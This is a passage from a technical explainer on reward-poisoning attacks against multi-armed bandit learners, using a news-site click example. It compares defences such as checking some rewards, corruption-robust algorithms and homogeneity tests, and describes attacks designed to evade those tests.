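Hiding the chosen arm protects the learner more, because it turns a strong attacker into a weak one. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) describes how a strong attacker saves his budget by corrupting the reward only when the learner picks an arm it rarely chooses, because that reward carries a large weight in the learner's estimates.

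The news site could record each click under a random code and use another server to store the list that links codes to articles. An attacker tampering with the click records would then not know which article a click belonged to. Deleting clicks at random would lower all the click rates in the same proportion, so their order would stay the same. This protection lasts only as long as the attacker cannot get the list.

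### Checking a few rewards

Rangi and colleagues study a learner that can pay to obtain the true reward of the arm it has just chosen, over a secure channel or through an audit. The defence assumes only that the attacker can't change these rewards. He may know everything and change all the others.

Their simplest learner, Secure-ETC (for "explore, then commit"), has two stages:

1. It tries the arms and checks every reward until it can identify the best arm with an error probability of at most 1/T.
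2. It chooses that arm in all remaining rounds and ignores the rewards.

False rewards in the second stage have no effect, because the learner doesn't use them. The error probability is 1/T because committing to the wrong arm can add at most T to the regret, so this risk adds at most 1 to the expected regret.

Suppose the news site shows its articles in turn and drops one when its average plus Slivkins's bonus is below the leader's average minus the bonus. With 100,000 visitors, it would typically drop article 3 after about 256 showings and article 2 after about 1,023. Counting the showings of article 1, this takes about 2,300 checks. With a million visitors it takes about 2,760, because the number of checks is proportional to log T. The regret is of the same order as for ordinary UCB without an attack.

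Rangi and colleagues also propose Secure-UCB, because Secure-ETC has a small probability of still exploring when the run ends. Secure-UCB adds a bonus of √(400 log T/N) to each arm's average, where N counts only checked rewards. The learner checks the chosen arm's reward as long as N is at most 1,200 (log T)/D², where D is a cautious estimate of the gap between the two best arms. D starts at 0, so the learner checks every reward at first.

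In the published pseudocode for Secure-UCB, an unchecked reward changes neither the arm's average nor its count. The bonus depends on the horizon rather than the current round, so no score changes after the first unchecked round. Secure-UCB then chooses the same arm until the end, so it also explores and then commits.

Its constants are large. On the news site D should not exceed 0.3, so with 100,000 visitors the limit is at least 153,500 checks per article. That is more than the number of visitors, so the site would check every reward. With a million visitors it would stop after roughly 305,000 checks, and with ten million after roughly 356,000. Rangi and colleagues prove that the number of checks grows logarithmically, but only a very large site would benefit.

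A learner provably needs about log T checks to keep its regret at the order of log T. In the proof, the attacker reports 0 in every unchecked round, whichever arm the learner chose, so those rewards contain no information. After n checks, the probability of choosing a wrong arm is still at least about e^(−dn), where d measures how easily the arms can be told apart by their true rewards. Over T rounds this adds about gap × T × e^(−dn) to the regret, which stays near log T only if n grows roughly like (log T)/d. This attacker doesn't use the expected rewards, so hiding them wouldn't reduce the number of checks needed.

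### A fixed number of checks

If the site can make only B checks and the attacker can change every unchecked reward, the regret in some problems is at least of order T√(K/B). With B/K checks per arm, the learner can't reliably detect a gap smaller than about √(K/B), so it may lose that much in every round. Secure-ETC avoids this by checking until it has resolved the gap, however many checks that takes. Rangi and colleagues show that if a check counts as much as a lost click, the sum of checks and regret is at least of order T^(2/3) in the worst case.

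A limited number of checks helps more when the attacker is weak and has a limited budget. Secure-BARBAR is designed for this case. It builds on BARBAR, a learner by Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019) that divides the run into epochs. In each epoch, BARBAR picks arms at random, with lower probability for those that looked worse in the previous epoch, and calculates average rewards from that epoch alone.

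Secure-BARBAR first spends its checks equally on all arms. After that, it doesn't let an arm's average for an epoch differ from its checked average by more than

(estimated gap)/16 + √(K log(2/p)/(2B)),

where p is the error probability it accepts. With 3,000 checks on the news site and p = 0.05, the second term is about 0.043, and the first is at most 0.0625. If the checked averages are 0.9 and 0.6, the attacker can't push article 1 below 0.79 or raise article 2 above 0.71, so article 1 stays ahead.

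If we ignore the number of arms and logarithmic factors, an attacker who changes rewards by a total of C adds at most the smaller of C and T/√B to the regret. Once C exceeds T/√B, a larger budget does not raise this limit. Rangi and colleagues outline a similar method for strong attackers, but it requires the learner to know C.

### Learners that allow for false rewards

A learner that can't check any rewards can still be designed to tolerate some falsification. This defence assumes a limit C on the total change to the rewards, but allows for an attacker who knows everything.

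The first results were for weak attackers, whose budget C is the sum over all rounds of the largest change they prepare in each round. According to Wang and colleagues' summary in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) proved regret bounds of order K(log T + C)/gap for a learner that knows C and CK²(log T)/gap for one that doesn't. BARBAR improves the second bound to K(log T)²/gap + KC, so a weak attacker needs a budget proportional to T to cause linear regret.

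The learners for unknown C rely on random choices. Suppose BARBAR shows an article at random in 100 of an epoch's 10,000 rounds. A weak attacker who can falsify that article's reward in 100 rounds will falsify about one of the 100 showings, which shifts the article's average by about 0.01. A strong attacker waits until the site shows the article and can falsify all 100 showings, which may shift the average by as much as 1.

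Against strong attackers, Wang and colleagues use a learner called SE-WR (successive elimination with wide confidence radius). It pulls all remaining arms in turn and allows each average an error of

√(log(2KT/δ)/N) + C/N,

where N is the number of pulls and δ is the error probability. The second term covers the possibility that the attacker has spent his whole budget on this one arm. The learner drops an arm when its average is more than twice this allowance below the best average.

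The algorithm's regret is at most of order (log T)/gap, summed over the worse arms, plus KC. A term of order KC is unavoidable. Suppose one of K articles gets a click from every visitor and the others get none, and a strong attacker deletes the first C clicks. All the articles look the same until the site has shown the good one C times, so the site may have to show every article about C times to find it. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with the other articles, because they get no clicks.

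A weak attacker would have to prepare a false reward for the good article in every round, so his budget would last only C rounds. Wang and colleagues conclude that a strong attacker can do K times as much damage with the same budget. But the bound they quote for BARBAR also contains KC, so it alone doesn't establish the factor of K.

This protection loses the learner clicks even if nobody attacks. With 100,000 visitors and C set to 0, SE-WR would typically lose about 470 clicks on the news site while identifying the best article. With C set to 1,000, it would lose about 5,600. With C above about 5,100, SE-WR would never collect enough data to drop article 2 and would show it as often as article 1 until the end.

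### When the learner does not know C

A learner designed for a particular C has no guarantee against a larger attack, and an operator rarely knows how much an attacker can change. A limit on accounts could help the operator choose C. If a rival controls at most 100 accounts and each can give ten ratings between 0 and 1, the operator could set C to 1,000. For linear bandits, *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) shows that the learner can safely use a value of C that is too high, though this can increase its regret bound.

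Without any such limit, a learner that does well in normal use is easier to attack. Wang and colleagues adapt earlier results to show that if a learner's regret without an attack is R, some attack with a total change of order R makes its regret linear. A learner with low regret soon abandons arms that look poor, so the attacker has few rewards to change. A learner whose regret grows like log T therefore can't withstand attacks whose total change grows much faster than log T. To withstand a total change of up to order √T, a learner has to accept regret of that order even without an attack.

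Wang and colleagues construct two kinds of learner for attacks of unknown size C. One works in phases that double in length and assumes a smaller attack in each phase than in the last. It may drop the best arm once it assumes too small an attack, but by then the remaining arms are nearly as good. The other runs several copies of a robust learner, each designed for a different C, and uses a second algorithm to choose which copy to follow.

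A regret bound is uninformative once it reaches T, since no learner can lose more than 1 per round. The table shows roughly when this happens on the news site, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Learner | Attacker | Part of the bound that depends on C | Empty from C, 100,000 visitors | Empty from C, a million visitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE-WR, knows C | Strong | KC | 33,000 | 333,000 |
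| Phases, C unknown | Strong | KC² | 183 | 577 |
| Several copies, chosen by CORRAL | Strong | KC√T | 105 | 333 |
| Several copies, chosen by EXP3.P | Strong | √(KC) × T^(2/3) | 718 | 3,333 |
| BARBAR, C unknown | Weak | KC | 33,000 | 333,000 |

The constants would make the true limits lower. For comparison, an attacker who overwrites article 1's rewards against ordinary UCB needs to delete at most about 276 clicks in a million rounds, about half the 577 at which the phase learner's bound no longer guarantees anything. The phase learner's advantage grows with the number of visitors. With 100 million, the two figures are about 370 and 5,800.

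Wang and colleagues tested their learners on ten arms with expected rewards from 0.9 down to 0.45, over 200,000 rounds. The attacker used Jun and colleagues' method until a budget of 3,000, 6,000 or 9,000 ran out. SE-WR, which knew the budget, kept its regret sublinear. Among the learners that didn't know the budget, only those that ran several copies kept their regret sublinear when it was 9,000, while a learner by Lykouris and colleagues did not.

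But 9,000 is larger than T^(2/3), which is about 3,400 here, so none of the bounds for unknown C gives a guarantee at that level. The learners withstood this particular attack, though a different one with the same budget could still cause linear regret.

Later work hasn't removed this limit. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* extends the relation between normal regret and vulnerability to linear bandits with Gaussian noise, where a total change of order √T is again enough. The learner in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* must know both C and T. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) credits Yang and colleagues (2020) with separating learners that know the budget from those that don't.

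### Robust Thompson sampling

*Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* applies a similar allowance to Thompson sampling. After n pulls of an arm, the learner adds C/(n + 1) to the centre of the arm's belief distribution, as if the attacker had spent the whole budget C on lowering that arm's rewards. With C = 25, this adds 0.25 after 99 pulls and 0.025 after 999. The learner therefore keeps trying an arm that looks bad until the attacker's budget is too small to explain its low average reward.

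If the learner knows C, its regret is of order √(KT log K) + KC. If it doesn't, the operator sets the allowance to √(T log K/K), which is about 605 on the news site with a million visitors, and the guarantee holds for attacks up to that size. The proof shows how the regret grows, but its constant of 72(e^64 + 5), about 4.5 × 10^29, makes the bound too large to be useful for any real run.

The paper's simulations are therefore better evidence that the method works at realistic scales. With five arms, 5,000 rounds and C = 25, the regret of ordinary UCB and Thompson sampling rose quickly throughout, while the robust version soon found the best arm. When the learner didn't know C, its regret rose sharply once the attack passed a certain size, as the theory predicts. The formula puts this threshold at about 40 for this test.

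The paper also describes a contextual version for readers with different tastes. This version gives less weight to records from unusual contexts, because one false record from a rare kind of reader can otherwise greatly distort the estimates. In simulations, it was about as robust as CW-OFUL, an earlier learner based on confidence bounds.

### Testing whether an arm's rewards have changed

A site can also try to detect the attack. Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, propose a homogeneity test, which looks for signs that an arm's recorded rewards don't all come from one distribution. (Huazheng Wang, of the paper on linear bandits, is one of the three.)

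After every pull, the site calculates the arm's average reward and an interval of β(N) on either side, with the same β(N) that Jun and colleagues' attacker uses. Without an attack, all these intervals contain their arm's true expected reward with probability at least 1 − δ, so each arm's intervals should overlap. If an arm's intervals have no point in common, the site raises an alarm. The risk of a false alarm is at most δ over the whole run, as long as the true expected rewards stay fixed. Shifts in readers' interests could also trigger the alarm.

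The test easily detects Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB. In the earlier two-arm example, the attacker leaves arm 1's first reward of 1 unchanged, which gives an interval from 0.69 to 1.31. At the second pull he lowers the average to −0.72, and the new interval runs from −0.97 to −0.47. The intervals don't overlap, so the site raises an alarm at once. In simulations with 10 and 30 arms, the test detected this attack with high probability.

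Wang, Wang and Wang then design an attack that passes the test. The attacker leaves the first reward of the run, r₁, unchanged. For each of the other non-target arms, he lowers the first reward to well below r₁ and subtracts the same amount from each later reward, so the arm's rewards still look as if they come from one distribution. He keeps the average reward of the arm that gave r₁ at r₁ − β(1) − β(N), the lowest value that passes the test.

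As N grows, this average approaches r₁ − β(1). The attack works against UCB and ε-greedy if that value is below the target's expected reward. With ten arms, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, β(1) is 0.36. If the target's expected reward is 0.5 and r₁ is 0.8, the attacker can lower the first arm's average to about 0.44 and succeed. If r₁ is 0.9, the attacker can only lower it to 0.54, and so either fails or triggers the alarm. When the attack works, the total change to the rewards and the number of pulls of other arms are both of order log T.

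This obstacle depends on what the attacker knows in round 1. He doesn't change r₁ because he hasn't seen any rewards from the target arm and rewards in this model have no lower limit, so he can't tell how far to reduce r₁. An attacker who knows the expected rewards, or just an upper bound on the gap, can subtract a large enough constant from every reward of arm 1, starting with the first. The altered rewards then all come from a single distribution with the same noise as before, and the test is no more likely to raise an alarm than it would be without an attack.

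When the rewards are clicks, the attacker doesn't need a bound on the gap. If he overwrites article 1's rewards with 0 from the first showing, its average is always 0 and all its intervals overlap, so the test, which detects only changes, misses the attack.

The test works better against attacks that start late. Suppose the news site has shown article 1 a thousand times and recorded an average reward of 0.9. An attacker who then starts overwriting the article's rewards with zeros needs 500 of them to bring the average down to 0.6, but the test raises an alarm after about 261. If the attacker starts before the site has shown article 1 about 300 times, the test allows enough deviation for the average to reach 0.6 without an alarm.

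Wang, Wang and Wang don't specify what the site should do after an alarm, though they mention restarting the reward estimates. If the attacker still has access, he can falsify the new records from the first one onwards, and the test won't detect it.

### How smaller changes can help the attacker

A site can compare an article's rewards with what it knows about articles in general. Suppose nearly all its front-page articles get clicks from at least 25% of visitors. Even an article at 25% would go 40 showings without a click only about once in 100,000 cases, so an attack that overwrites rewards with 0 would soon stand out.

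An attacker who knows the click rates can avoid this by lowering article 1's apparent rate only to 0.5, though in the earlier example this takes about sixteen times as many deleted clicks as overwriting. Replaying rewards from article 3 also gives article 1 a plausible rate, and the attacker doesn't need to know the exact click rates.

Neither method would hide the attack from a site that also checks some rewards. To promote article 2, the attacker has to push article 1's recorded click rate at least 0.3 below its true rate. If the recorded rate is 0.5, a site that checks 20 rewards would typically find 18 clicks. If the true rate were 0.5, 18 or more clicks would occur only about once in 5,000 cases.

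An attack is harder to detect when the gap between two articles' click rates is small, because a small change is enough to reverse their order. If article 1 had a click rate of 0.61, an attacker who knew both rates could lower its recorded rate to 0.59, and the site would need several thousand checks to notice. The site would lose only one click per hundred visitors, but article 2 would get nearly all of article 1's readers.
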